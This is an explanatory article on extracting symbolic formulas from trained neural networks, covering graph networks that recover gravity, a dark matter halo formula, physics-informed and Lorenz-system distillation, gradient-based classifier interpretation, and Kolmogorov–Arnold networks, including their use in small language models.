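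### Forces or accelerations

Even the best variants did not fully recover the two laws that depend on mass. The force between two particles under the inverse-square law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the mass of the receiving particle, but the recovered formulas contain only m₂. The formulas that Cranmer and colleagues printed for these laws in 2020 also omit m₁, and both studies count such formulas as successes.

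The mass is missing because the matrix A(vᵢ) in the derivation above can depend on the receiver's own properties, including its mass. The messages are forces if the node function divides their sum by m₁, but accelerations, with m₁ already cancelled out, if it passes the sum on unchanged. Both versions predict the same motion, so they fit any amount of data equally well.

The formulas that Tan and colleagues print for charges and springs also leave out m₁, but in these cases the force does not depend on m₁, so the messages are forces. In each printed example, the network has learned either the force or the acceleration, whichever does not depend on the receiver's mass, perhaps because that function is easier for an MLP to fit.

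A reader who mistook the message for a force would wrongly conclude that the pull on a particle does not depend on its own mass. Distilling the node function as well would prevent this mistake. The data determine only the combined formula for the acceleration, so the edge and node functions can divide it between them in different ways.

The same freedom appears whenever a network computes an intermediate quantity that training does not check directly:

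- In *Pruning Demo*, a network learned y = 2.5x₀² − 1.3·sin(x₄) through two intermediate outputs. Leaving out one tiny term, PySR's formulas for them were −9.18x₀² + (x₀ + 3.79)·sin(x₄) and 9.05x₀² − 4.99·sin(x₄). Neither looks like part of the original, but the last layer combines them into 2.57x₀² − 1.28·sin(x₄) plus small terms.
- Cranmer and colleagues also trained networks to learn energies instead of forces. For charged particles, PySR or Eureqa should find a multiple of q₁q₂/r, and the search did find 0.0019q₁q₂/r, along with extra terms that depend only on the charges. Those terms do not affect the motion, which depends only on how the energy changes with position.
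- In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), a network trained on gravitational motion used two internal variables. Each was a mixture of the distance and its rate of change.

A formula for an internal quantity is therefore one of many equally accurate descriptions, and choosing among them takes an extra assumption.

### Gravity from the orbits of the planets

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) later added such assumptions to separate force from acceleration. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, they trained a graph network on 30 years of positions for 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Each body had one adjustable number sᵢ in place of its mass, which the network was not given. The network divided each body's summed messages by sᵢ to get its acceleration, as in Newton's second law. The researchers also built in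 Newton's third law by computing one message per pair and using its negative for the other direction.

Together these two rules fix the meaning of the messages. Gravity accelerates body i towards body j by G·mⱼ/r², where G is the gravitational constant, so the message to i must have size sᵢ·G·mⱼ/r². Likewise, the message to j has size sⱼ·G·mᵢ/r². The third law makes these sizes equal, so sᵢ·mⱼ = sⱼ·mᵢ for every pair, and the adjustable numbers must be proportional to the masses. Lemos and colleagues set the Sun's number to 1, which fixes the scale. The messages can no longer be accelerations, because two bodies with different masses do not have equal and opposite accelerations.

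PySR fitted the edge function on 500 data points, using only the four basic arithmetic operations, and tested more than 100 million formulas. The one with the best score was Newton's law, with both masses:

F = −G·M₁·M₂·**r** / r³

Here **r** is the vector between the bodies and r is its length. The masses the network had learned were off by 9.1% on average. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the edge function with the formula and retrained the masses, which reduced the average error to 1.6%. The remaining errors were largest for bodies such as Saturn's small moon Phoebe, which hardly affect the motion of anything else. The mass of such a body cancels out of its own acceleration, so the mass can't be inferred from the body's orbit.

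The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from. The network's orbits drifted visibly after a few months. With the retrained masses, the formula was as accurate as Newtonian gravity with the correct masses.

This was a harder test than the simulations, because the masses were unknown and the distances and forces covered a huge range. But the positions came from NASA's HORIZONS system, which computes them by fitting a gravitational model to observations, so the data were cleaner than raw telescope measurements and already had the law of gravity built in. Lemos and colleagues also knew which assumptions would help. Besides assuming the two Newtonian laws, they randomly rotated the solar system during training, used spherical coordinates and put distances on a logarithmic scale. They acknowledge that they could recover the law only with such prior knowledge. Someone looking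 for an unknown law would have to guess which assumptions to make.

### A new formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also tried the method on a problem with no known answer. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and astronomers want to predict the density of matter around a halo from the halos nearby. The researchers took 215,854 halos from a simulation of the universe and connected those within about 150 million light years of each other. The target was the overdensity δ, which is the amount by which the density at a halo exceeds the average, divided by the average.

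Nobody knew how many components the messages should have, so they used the L1 penalty. After training, one component varied noticeably and the other 99 were practically constant. The search on this component and on the node function gave

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃·Mᵢ)

eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆·rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

where M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and the C's are fitted constants. The fitted exponent C₇ is 20.3, so a neighbour's influence drops very sharply at a certain distance. It falls from 89% of its maximum to 13% between 10% below that distance and 10% above it. In effect, the formula adds up the mass inside a sphere.

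Like the new formula, the hand-designed one that Cranmer and colleagues used for comparison adds up the mass inside a sphere. The new formula divides this sum by a term that grows with the halo's own mass, while the hand-designed one multiplies by such a term. The new formula has an average error of 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for the hand-designed one. Some of the improvement may come from flexibility, since the new formula has seven fitted constants and the old one has three. A second search without masses produced a formula based on velocities, which astronomers can observe more directly. Its error of 0.120 is about the same as that of the hand-designed formula, which uses masses.

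To test extrapolation, the researchers removed the densest fifth of the halos, those with δ above 1, and repeated the whole procedure. The search found the same form, and none of the constants changed by more than 5%. On the halos used for training, the network was more accurate, with an average error of 0.0634 compared with 0.0811 for the formula. On the denser halos, the formula was more accurate, because its error rose by only 10% while the network's more than doubled.

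The network supplied only the form of the formula, and the constants came from a fit to the halo data. This is a single test on one simulation.

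## Formulas from other small networks

Researchers knew from Newtonian mechanics which part of a particle network should contain the force. Tan and colleagues also distilled networks that solve differential equations, and one that had to find its own variables. Other researchers have distilled classifiers, which output a category instead of a quantity.

### Solutions of known differential equations

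A differential equation relates a quantity to its own rates of change. The heat equation, for example, gives the change over time t of the temperature u at position x along a rod:

∂u/∂t = α · ∂²u/∂x²

The constant α measures how fast heat spreads. Researchers train a physics-informed neural network with the usual penalty for fitting the data poorly, plus a penalty for violating such an equation. The network takes x and t as inputs and outputs u, and the training program differentiates the network to measure how much the two sides of the equation differ.

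Tan and colleagues trained a physics-informed network for each of three systems, which were heat in a rod, a travelling wave and a damped oscillator. Each network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and used only ten data points. Ordinary networks with the same design and data were much less accurate. The researchers then evaluated each physics-informed network at 5,000 points and ran PySR on the results, which took about five minutes per system.

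| System | True solution | Distilled formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | sin(3.142x) · e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t) |
| Wave | sin(3.142x) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) |
| Oscillator | 1.005 · e^(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) |

The heat formula implies that α is 1.981/π² = 0.201. That is closer to the true value of 0.200 than the 0.196 that the network learned as a separate parameter.

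The oscillator formula has a frequency of 19.625 instead of 19.90 and lacks the phase of −0.100. These errors partly cancel, so the two cosines are in phase at t = 0.36 and never more than 0.18 radians apart over the sampled range, t = 0 to t = 1. The formula is less satisfactory as physics. It starts with a velocity of −2, while the true oscillator starts at rest. The formula's frequency and damping correspond to a stiffness of 389, although the researchers had built the correct value of 400 into the penalty. Adding a phase would have taken only two more nodes.

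Much of the success came from the differential equations. For heat and waves, the researchers also penalised departures from zero at both ends and from the known starting state, sin(πx), which is a factor in the answer. Together with the equation, these conditions determine the whole solution except for one constant, so the ten data points were needed only to find that constant. For the oscillator, the data stopped at t = 0.361, after slightly more than one period, but the researchers enforced the equation at 30 points in time between 0 and 1, with the damping and stiffness already given. Anyone with the same information could have solved all three problems on paper. The procedure would be more useful for an equation with a short solution that nobody has found.

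*DeSyR* (Niu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the network only to suggest forms, so that the network's errors stay out of the formula. It runs PySR on the network's outputs, keeps several candidates of different lengths, and refits each candidate's constants to the differential equation and its conditions alone. For example, if the candidate is sin(ax) · e^(−bt), the heat equation requires b = αa², and a temperature of zero at x = 1 requires a to be a multiple of π. Refitting therefore changes a from 3.144 to π and, if α is known, b from 1.981 to 1.974. On seven problems with known solutions, the mean relative errors were around 10⁻¹⁴ or smaller, close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

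Refitting the constants cannot fix a formula that has the wrong form. No choice of constants makes e^(−bt) · cos(ωt) both start at rest and decay, so the oscillator would need a longer candidate from the Pareto front. Some programs test formulas directly against the differential equation, without first training an ordinary network. Niu and colleagues compared their method with one of these programs and report that their formulas satisfied the equations more closely.

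### A chaotic system behind ten channels

In the next experiment, the network had to find suitable variables as well as the equations. Tan and colleagues simulated the Lorenz system, a much simplified model of convection. Its three variables change at the rates

ẋ = 10(y − x)

ẏ = x(28 − z) − y

ż = xy − 2.7z

The system is chaotic, so small differences between trajectories grow exponentially. Every trajectory still settles onto the same two-lobed shape, called an attractor. The researchers mixed x, y and z into ten channels with fixed random weights. The network's only input was these channels, and its task was to predict their rates of change.

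A linear encoder compresses the ten channels into three numbers. An MLP predicts how fast these three numbers change, and a linear decoder converts the result back into ten channels. The researchers distilled the MLP, which has to learn everything nonlinear because the encoder and decoder can only form weighted sums and add constants.

As with the forces in the particle networks, the network can learn any independent mixtures of x, y and z, and the equations look different in each set of variables. If u = x + y and v = x − y, for example, the single product xy becomes (u² − v²)/4. Distilled equations can therefore look nothing like the textbook ones and still describe the same motion. In the network's variables h₀, h₁ and h₂, one of them was

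ḣ₁ = h₀(−0.34h₁ − 4.46) − (h₁ + 0.53)(0.01h₂² − 16.31) + 8.72h₂

The change of coordinates explains only part of the difference. When multiplied out, this formula contains a cubic term, −0.01h₁h₂². The Lorenz equations have no terms above quadratic, and a linear change of variables can't raise their degree. Another of the three distilled equations also has cubic terms, so the set only approximates the Lorenz system. Its trajectories still trace the two lobes when mapped back to the original coordinates.

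The network's mean squared error was 8.18 on the second half of the simulated trajectory, which the researchers had kept for testing. Replacing the MLP with the formulas raised it to 15.65. Both errors are small compared with the variance of the data, about 8,600. Part of the increase arose because the encoder had learned coordinates that suited the MLP. SymTorch can pass gradients through a formula, so Tan and colleagues held the formulas fixed and trained the linear layers for another 200 passes through the data, which reduced the error to 12.66.

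The ranking reversed on 200 new trajectories with random starting points, where the formulas had a much lower average error than the network, with or without fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues suggest that the MLP had overfitted its single training trajectory with piecewise rules. The original test could hardly have exposed this, because the second half of a long trajectory covers the same attractor as the first. Random starting points probably lie off the attractor, where a ReLU network extrapolates linearly, while the true and distilled equations are both polynomials.

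The experiment was easy in that the mixing was linear, the data had no noise, the exact rates of change were available, and the researchers chose three internal variables because they knew the answer. The experiment recreates an older benchmark in which the encoder was nonlinear and SINDy supplied the equations from a fixed library. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) extends that approach to noisy measurements of the Lorenz system and recovers interpretable equations and an estimate of the noise.

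*Learning Prognostic Variables for AI Convective Parameterizations via Symbolic Distillation* (Schönfeld, Beucler and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar idea on a problem without a known answer. Climate models use grids too coarse to resolve convection, but recent weather contains information about it. The researchers trained a network to compress this history into a few memory variables, then looked for equations that would update those variables from present conditions. On simulated rainfall, a system of linear equations recovered most of the benefit of the memory. A brief trial of PySR did not give competitive results. As a quick test before any search, the researchers recommend training a flexible network to predict the variables' rates of change, because if that network fails, a short formula will fail too.

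### What a classifier measures

Suppose a network sorts points into two classes according to whether some quantity g exceeds 1. The labels would be the same if the rule were g³ > 1, so the network may compute g³ or any other increasing function of g. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, writes the network's output, before the last step that turns it into a probability, as

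f(x) = φ(g(x))

where φ is an unknown invertible function. A search that fits f has to find a formula for φ as well as for g, and φ may not have a short one.

Wetzel removes φ by using gradients. The gradient of a function lists its slopes with respect to each input, and by the chain rule

∇f = φ′(g) · ∇g

At each point φ′(g) is a single number, so it changes the gradient's length but not the line it lies along. The method therefore searches for a formula whose gradients match the network's when both are scaled to length 1.

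One test problem has the rule x₁² + 2x₂² > 1. A network trained on it might compute f = g³, where g = x₁² + 2x₂². At the point (1, 1), g is 3 and f is 27, so a search that compared outputs would reject the correct formula. The gradient of g there is (2, 4) and the gradient of f is (54, 108). Divided by their lengths, both become (0.447, 0.894). The wrong candidate x₁² + x₂² has the gradient (2, 2), which becomes (0.707, 0.707), so a search that compared normalized gradients would penalize it by the squared distance, 0.10.

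Wetzel tested the method on six rules with two to six inputs, using 10,000 points for each. By Wetzel's count, it recovered the exact form of four rules and good approximations of the other two. A search for formulas that reproduced the labels directly found three of the six.

For one of the approximations, the rule was x₁x₂/D > 1, where D stands for (x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)², and the search returned x₁x₂ − D. Wetzel attributes this to a series approximation of the division, but the two formulas classify every point identically, because D is positive and x₁x₂/D therefore exceeds 1 exactly when x₁x₂ − D exceeds 0. Yet neither formula is a function of the other. The labels determine only the boundary between the classes, which is even less than the argument about φ assumes.

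A seventh experiment shows that a formula can classify the data well without describing the network. In one class x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were both above 1, and in the other both were below 1, so either product was enough to tell the classes apart. The formula fitted to the labels used only x₁x₂. Gradient matching on a trained network gave x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and the network's output followed this sum closely but did not closely follow either product alone.

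The method loses the threshold, so someone has to fit it afterwards. It also handles one neuron at a time, so it misses anything spread over several. It can't identify a function of a single variable, because all the scaled gradients are then 1 or −1. Wetzel used a smoother activation function after finding that ReLU networks gave unreliable gradients, which makes the method harder to apply to existing ReLU networks.

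Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, applied gradient matching to networks trained without labelled quantities. The training examples show which data points belong together, such as two moments in the motion of the same particle, and the network learns to give both points the same number. A conserved quantity such as energy meets this requirement. For a particle on a spring, the search returned v² + x², which is twice the energy. In all 12 experiments, with up to 16 inputs, it found a formula equivalent to the known one. However, Patel and Wetzel picked the formula on each front that was closest to the known answer. That formula was often where the error fell most steeply, but in one of Wetzel's earlier tests the right formula lay on a flat stretch of the front, so someone who didn't know the answer would have had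 no reason to pick it.

### Hundreds or thousands of inputs

All these searches had at most 16 input variables, and the number of possible formulas grows very quickly with more. One remedy is to discard most of the inputs first. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Automated discovery of symbolic laws governing skill acquisition from naturally occurring data*. They trained a network on records of people practising mental skills, used its gradients to rank the inputs, and distilled its parts using only the important ones. In simulations with known learning laws, the method recovered every law when the noise was low. At the highest noise level, it still found the right inputs but not the form of the equations. On real records from the training service Lumosity, formulas with a single input fitted almost as well as longer ones, but there was no known law to check them against.

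*SymbolNet* (Tsoi, Loncar and colleagues, 2024) presents an equation learner that starts with all the inputs and can remove them during training. Each weight, input and operator has an adjustable threshold that can switch it off or simplify it. SymbolNet learns from labelled data rather than another network's outputs, so it is symbolic regression without distillation, but its results show how long a formula for an image becomes.

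For handwritten digits, SymbolNet produced ten formulas, one per digit, with 784 pixels as inputs. Formulas with an average complexity of 90 classified 80% of images correctly, and reaching 90% accuracy required an average complexity of about 300. For photographs of house numbers, which have 3,072 inputs, Tsoi and colleagues only tried to distinguish 1 from 7. A formula of complexity 122 gave a random 7 a higher score than a random 1 in 87.5% of cases.

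The formula for the digit 3, one of the shortest, is a weighted sum of 18 pixels plus a constant. Anybody can check it by hand, and it shows exactly which pixels matter. But pixels 485 and 487, two columns apart in the same row, have weights of 0.032 and −0.10, and the formula doesn't explain why ink counts for a 3 in one place and against it in the other. It describes the calculation completely without using any concept a person would use to recognise a 3, such as a curve or a gap.

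The same program gave a much more readable result on particle jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The 16 inputs were quantities that physicists had designed. The formula for jets from a Z boson was 0.43 · exp(−6.9c²), where c is one of these quantities, measured from its average. The formula gives a high score when that quantity is close to its average and a low score otherwise, which a physicist can compare with theory. The five jet formulas together reached 71% accuracy, against 75% for an ordinary network.

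Tsoi and colleagues leave interpreting the long formulas to future work, because their goal was speed. On a reprogrammable chip, a set of formulas for classifying digits, with an average complexity of 133, took 125 nanoseconds per image, compared with 4 microseconds for a heavily compressed image network of similar accuracy.

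## Networks with a learned curve on every connection

A formula search gets harder with every variable added, and discarding inputs beforehand helps only if few of them matter. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, instead combines variables only by adding them and does everything else with curves in one variable, which a person can plot and compare with familiar functions. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the current form of the design. Researchers have to train a network as a KAN from the start, so the method does not apply directly to existing networks.

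### Curves and sums

Where an MLP has a weight on each connection, a KAN has a learned curve, and its nodes only add:

new xⱼ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the value at node i of one layer, and φⱼᵢ is the curve on the connection to node j of the next. Each curve has the form

φ(x) = w₁ · x/(1 + e^(−x)) + w₂ · spline(x)

The first term is a fixed smooth function called SiLU. A spline is a chain of polynomial pieces, usually cubic, that join smoothly. Training adjusts its shape. With G pieces, a cubic spline has G + 3 adjustable coefficients, so a larger G allows finer detail.

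The name comes from a theorem by the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. Any continuous function of n variables, each between 0 and 1, can be written as

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) )

where p runs from 1 to n and q from 1 to 2n + 1. Two layers of curves are therefore always enough. But the theorem does not guarantee that the curves are smooth. They can even be fractal, and training can't fit such curves in practice. Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable* describes this as the reason that networks based on the theorem looked unpromising for so long. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the right curves, or that the curves have short formulas.

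Liu and colleagues allow any number of layers, which the theorem does not cover, and prove their own error bound. If f can be written as a KAN with sufficiently smooth curves, cubic splines can approximate it with an error of at most C/G⁴, however many variables f has. Doubling G divides the bound by 16. C can still depend on the number of variables, and nobody knows in advance whether a given function meets the smoothness condition. Liu and colleagues expect many to meet it, because most functions in science are smooth and combine only a few variables at a time.

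In a review quoted in a forum thread about the KAN paper, *kan kolmogorov arnold networks*, Vikas Dhiman objected that the paper hardly uses the theorem and that KANs are just MLPs with splines as activation functions. The second point is largely right. A spline is a weighted sum of fixed bump-shaped functions, so apart from the SiLU term, a KAN layer passes each input through a set of bumps and multiplies the results by an ordinary weight matrix. Liu and colleagues themselves call KANs "nothing more than combinations of splines and MLPs". Each curve can still be examined separately, which is what matters for extracting formulas.

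### From curves to a formula

Liu and colleagues demonstrate the conversion on data generated from f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²), imagining a user who does not know the formula.

1. The user trains a KAN with two inputs, five middle nodes and one output, which has 15 curves. Besides the prediction error, the loss includes the average magnitude of every curve and an entropy term, which is lowest when a few curves account for most of the total magnitude. After training, four of the five middle nodes contribute almost nothing.
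2. The program prunes the network. It keeps a middle node only if the largest curve leading into it and the largest curve leading out both have an average magnitude above 0.01. One node remains, with three curves that look like a sine wave in x, a parabola in y and an exponential of their sum.
3. For each curve, the program tries functions f from a list and fits c·f(ax + b) + d. It searches a grid of values for a and b, and finds c and d by linear regression.
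4. The user fixes the good fits by replacing the three splines with a sine, a square and an exponential.
5. The user retrains the remaining constants together on the original data. The error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, and the program prints 1.0·e^(1.0y² + 1.0·sin(3.14x)).

The fit needs the constants a, b, c and d because the network can shift and stretch its internal quantities without changing its output. For example, if the middle node holds h = 2(sin(πx) + y²) + 1, the last curve becomes exp((h − 1)/2).

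This procedure avoids a search over many variables because gradient descent has already determined which variables combine and in what order. Only a small search for each curve remains. With a list of 25 functions, matching three curves separately takes 75 fits, while testing every combination would take 25³ = 15,625.

The price is that a KAN has no multiplication. When Liu and colleagues trained one on f(x, y) = xy, it built the product from squares:

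xy = ((x + y)² − (x² + y²)) / 2

One middle node adds x and y, and the next curve squares the sum. The other middle node adds x² and y². The output is half the difference between the two results, so 3 and 5 give (64 − 34)/2 = 15. This takes six curves for a single product, and other formulas are possible. *KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up, shows a KAN that used ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 instead, and acknowledges that this was far from obvious from the network's diagram. For positive numbers, exp(log x + log y) also works. The follow-up therefore adds nodes that multiply. With one such node, the network learned xy using only straight lines.

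An unexpected form of a formula can also be informative. The relativistic sum of two velocities, in units of the speed of light, is (u + v)/(1 + uv). Liu and colleagues needed five layers to build this formula by hand, but a pruned KAN needed only two. They explain the difference with a known identity. The sum equals tanh(artanh u + artanh v), which uses only single-variable functions and one addition.

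### What researchers have recovered

Liu and colleagues also tried KANs on a problem from knot theory, where the task is to predict a whole number called a knot's signature from 17 other properties. Researchers at Google DeepMind had already used a neural network to find that three geometric quantities, λ, μ₁ and μ₂, matter most, and had then worked out the formula λμ₁/(μ₁² + μ₂²) by hand. It predicts the signature correctly for 83.1% of knots. A KAN converted automatically reached 84.0%, but its formula nests sines, tangents and exponentials and has more than 20 fitted constants. The researchers got something similar to the human formula only by assuming that the answer was a ratio of two polynomials:

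4.76λμ₁ / (3.09μ₂ + 6.05μ₁² + 3.54μ₂²)

This version is correct for 82.8% of knots. Liu and colleagues also trained 200 KANs to look for any relation among all 18 properties. These networks revealed three relations, all already known.

In another test, they looked for the boundary between electron states that spread through a material and states confined to a small part of it. In one model, the true boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the energy, and α and λ describe the material. The researchers allowed only linear and quadratic curves. Divided by 21.06 so that the first terms match, the result was

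αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 + 0.07E² + 0.17α² + 0.03E + 0.04α = 0

This formula classified 99.0% of states correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that a user could get close to the true answer by deleting small terms and rounding the coefficients. But 2.59 rounds to 3 instead of 2, so the user would also have to refit the constants.

*KAN 2.0* reports more successes in mechanics. For an oscillator moving in two dimensions, three training runs found three different conserved quantities: the energy along each axis and the angular momentum. For a pendulum, the fitted curves had the right forms for kinetic and potential energy.

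Prior knowledge helped in some cases and hurt in others. For one component of the stress in an elastic material, the researchers recovered the exact law after supplying a determinant as an extra input. For another, they started the network from the approximate law for small deformations, and it learned only minor corrections, with a loss of 7 × 10⁻³. A network that started from random curves instead found the right products, with a loss of 6 × 10⁻⁹.

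A KAN can also learn from another network's outputs. In a problem about the geometry of space around a black hole, a KAN trained alone got stuck at a loss of 10⁻³. It had learned the right function on one side of a point and the negative of that function on the other. Both were valid, but they did not join up. An MLP found a smooth solution with a loss of 10⁻⁸. The researchers trained a KAN to copy the MLP and then refined its splines, which reduced the loss to 10⁻¹⁵. This distills the MLP into splines, and a formula would still have to be fitted to them.

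### Where the conversion fails

Different functions can look almost the same over a limited range, especially after shifting and stretching. In *KAN 2.0*, the kinetic energy of a relativistic particle should have produced the function x^(−1/2), but x^(1/2) fitted the learned curve slightly better. When multiplied by a negative number, a square root also falls steeply at first and then levels off. The researchers could rule out x^(1/2) only because they knew that the energy must grow without limit as the particle approaches the speed of light.

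A preference for simple functions can settle such near-ties, but it may pick the wrong function. *KAN-SR* (2025) lets users select functions by lowest error or by a score that multiplies the error by a power of 5 that grows with complexity. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) turns off this preference because the complexity values depend on the chosen list of functions and could favour a simpler but wrong one.

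Errors also build up across layers. A slightly wrong function in the first layer changes the inputs of every later curve, so a function that fits its own curve well can still ruin the output. Sovrano and colleagues therefore test each candidate function inside the network. They replace one curve with the candidate, retrain the whole network for 100 steps and measure the final error. After trying every candidate, they keep the best one and move to the next curve.

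Sovrano and colleagues compared testing candidate functions inside the network with fitting each curve separately. They used 25 candidate functions and ten equations from Feynman's lectures, and varied the network's width and other settings. Testing inside the network gave the lowest median error on seven equations. In the most extreme case, it reduced the median squared error from 9.49 to 0.0212. On the other three equations, separate fitting did best, with curves built from smooth bumps instead of splines. A faster method, which learns the choice of functions during training, produced no successful run on two equations at the standard settings. The researchers measured prediction error and not how often the formula was right, partly because equivalent formulas can look different.

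Sometimes the curves contain no recognisable functions. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) trained a standard KAN on sin(x + y²). The network fitted the data fairly well, but none of its curves resembled a sine or a square. Adding gates that can switch connections off produced the expected x and y² in the first layer, but the sine was still spread over two later layers. The network could put the sine on one curve only when its depth was also learned.

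*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) instead includes symbolic functions in training. It also measures how well a sum of simple functions can reproduce each active curve. This measure needs a limit on term size, because large terms that nearly cancel can fit a curve accurately but have unstable coefficients.

A network may be hard to read even if every curve is matched perfectly to a named function. A KAN with ten inputs, two middle layers of 100 nodes and one output has 11,100 curves. Written out as one formula, it contains about 110,000, because the curves leading into the first middle layer are repeated for every node in the second. *KAN 2.0* acknowledges that each curve may be interpretable but that their combined output becomes harder to follow as the network grows, so a KAN may stay interpretable only while it is fairly small.

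### Comparisons with ordinary networks

In the first abstract of *KAN*, Liu and colleagues wrote that KANs outperform MLPs in accuracy and interpretability. They later restricted this claim to "small-scale AI + Science tasks". The paper's evidence was already mixed. KANs represented 15 special functions, such as Bessel functions, more accurately than MLPs with the same number of parameters, but the two did about equally well on the Feynman equations. On the knot problem, a KAN with about 200 parameters reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 78% for DeepMind's network with about 300,000. Soon afterwards, a laboratory at Georgia Tech reached 80% with a 60-parameter MLP, and Liu and colleagues added this result to their paper.

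A KAN can need far more computation than an MLP with a similar number of parameters. *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) reports about 1.63 million arithmetic operations for an MLP and 52.9 million, or 32 times as many, for a KAN with nearly as many parameters. This helps explain why comparisons of the two disagree. *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data* (2024) found KANs several percentage points more accurate than MLPs with a similar number of parameters, but the KANs used more operations.

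*KAN or MLP* (2024) compared KANs and MLPs with equal numbers of either parameters or operations. MLPs usually did better in machine learning, vision, language and audio, while KANs did better only at representing symbolic formulas. An MLP with spline activations matched or beat KANs on those formulas too, so the advantage seems to come from the splines rather than from putting a curve on every connection. Liu and colleagues had also shown a KAN learning five peaks of a curve one after another without forgetting the earlier ones, but *KAN or MLP* found no such advantage in a more standard test.

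Liu and colleagues acknowledge that KANs usually train about ten times more slowly than MLPs with the same number of parameters, but call this an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit. *KAN 2.0* reports that a training run that took a day now takes 20 seconds on the same kind of processor, but says KANs still lag behind MLPs, especially at large scales.

They also defend KANs against ordinary symbolic regression, which they say either succeeds or fails without giving useful intermediate results. This overstates the problem for programs like PySR, which return a range of formulas that trade accuracy against simplicity. They argue more convincingly that a symbolic search can't find a Bessel function if it is missing from the list of operators, while a KAN can still learn the curve, and a person may recognise it.

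### KAN layers in transformers

*A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) says KAN layers increasingly replace MLPs in many kinds of networks, including transformers. In a language model, they fit most naturally in the feed-forward layer, and *GPT Meets Graphs and KAN Splines* (2025) explored this with GPT-2. *FlashKAT* (2025) lists three obstacles: KANs need more parameters and computation, splines run poorly on GPUs, and large KANs train unstably. The Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer, which performed well on images, replaces splines with ratios of polynomials shared within groups of connections.

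The most detailed study of language models is *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves and Vicente, 2026). Alves and Vicente trained a transformer with six layers and about ten million parameters on 60,000 short exchanges written in the voice of a fish. Each feed-forward layer maps 384 numbers to 384 numbers and so has 147,456 curves, or 884,736 in the whole model. They reconstructed every curve and found that only 0.4% were practically inactive and 87.8% were clearly not straight lines.

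They then took the 50 most active curves in each layer, 300 in all, and tried to fit each with one of six simple functions. They counted a fit as good if it explained more than 99% of the curve's variation. The share of good fits depended heavily on the number of pieces in the splines, even though the models predicted text about equally well.

| Pieces per spline | Adjustable coefficients per curve | Curves with a good simple fit |
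|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 93.3% |
| 5 | 9 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 14 | 13.3% |

The figure in the first row is therefore high mostly because the splines had little freedom. A curve made of two cubic pieces and a SiLU term cannot differ much from a single cubic, the form that fitted most often. Alves and Vicente say that these fits show only that the curves are smooth and simple over the observed range, not that the model follows symbolic laws. Another obstacle is that the input to each curve is an unnamed entry of an internal vector.

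Testing candidate functions inside a network this large would take a huge amount of computation. With 25 functions per curve and 100 training steps per function, as in the method of Sovrano and colleagues, converting all 884,736 curves would take about 2.2 billion steps, whereas Alves and Vicente trained the whole model in 8,000.

The curves do let researchers remove individual connections. The researchers deleted the least active 20–25% of connections with almost no increase in loss, but removing a similar share of an MLP's neurons also did little harm.

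KAN layers did not make the models better at language either. Alves and Vicente trained several KAN variants and ordinary MLPs on about ten million words, mostly transcribed speech and speech to children. They tested whether the models gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Across 59,875 pairs and ten training runs for each of the main designs, average accuracy ranged only from 62.4% to 63.1%. One KAN variant beat the standard MLP by 0.7 percentage points on the main test, but the MLP scored highest on a supplementary one. In larger models of about 286 million parameters, the same variant was worse at predicting text than an MLP, even after the researchers had stabilised its training.

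## Fitting formulas to a model's outputs alone

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks make formulas easier to find, but only for someone who can choose the network's design. Many models are available only as a service that answers queries, and even a researcher who has the weights may not know which part to distil. In either case, a researcher can still fit a formula to the whole model's outputs without examining its internals. Tan and colleagues did this with their physics-informed networks, and it worked because each network approximated a short formula over its whole range. Classifiers and language models may not approximate one, and a formula that seems to explain their outputs can describe little more than a few unusual data points.

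### Formulas for one neighbourhood

One way to simplify the problem is to describe the model only near a single input. LIME, a common method for explaining predictions, makes perturbed copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a linear formula to the results. The coefficients show which inputs matter most for that prediction. SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025, uses symbolic regression instead, so the formula can include products, ratios and curves. Tan and colleagues built SLIME into SymTorch. For a model f and an input x*, the program looks for the formula s that minimises

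Σ w(z) · (f(z) − s(z))² + M · Σ (f(z′) − s(z′))²

The first sum runs over synthetic points z, drawn from a normal distribution around x*. The factor w(z) = exp(−|z − x*|²/σ²) gives closer points more weight. The second sum runs over the J real data points z′ nearest to x*, and M sets their importance. Real neighbours help because random perturbation can produce inputs that never occur, such as a house with more bedrooms than rooms. They also determine how widely the synthetic points spread, since by default those points have half the neighbours' variance.

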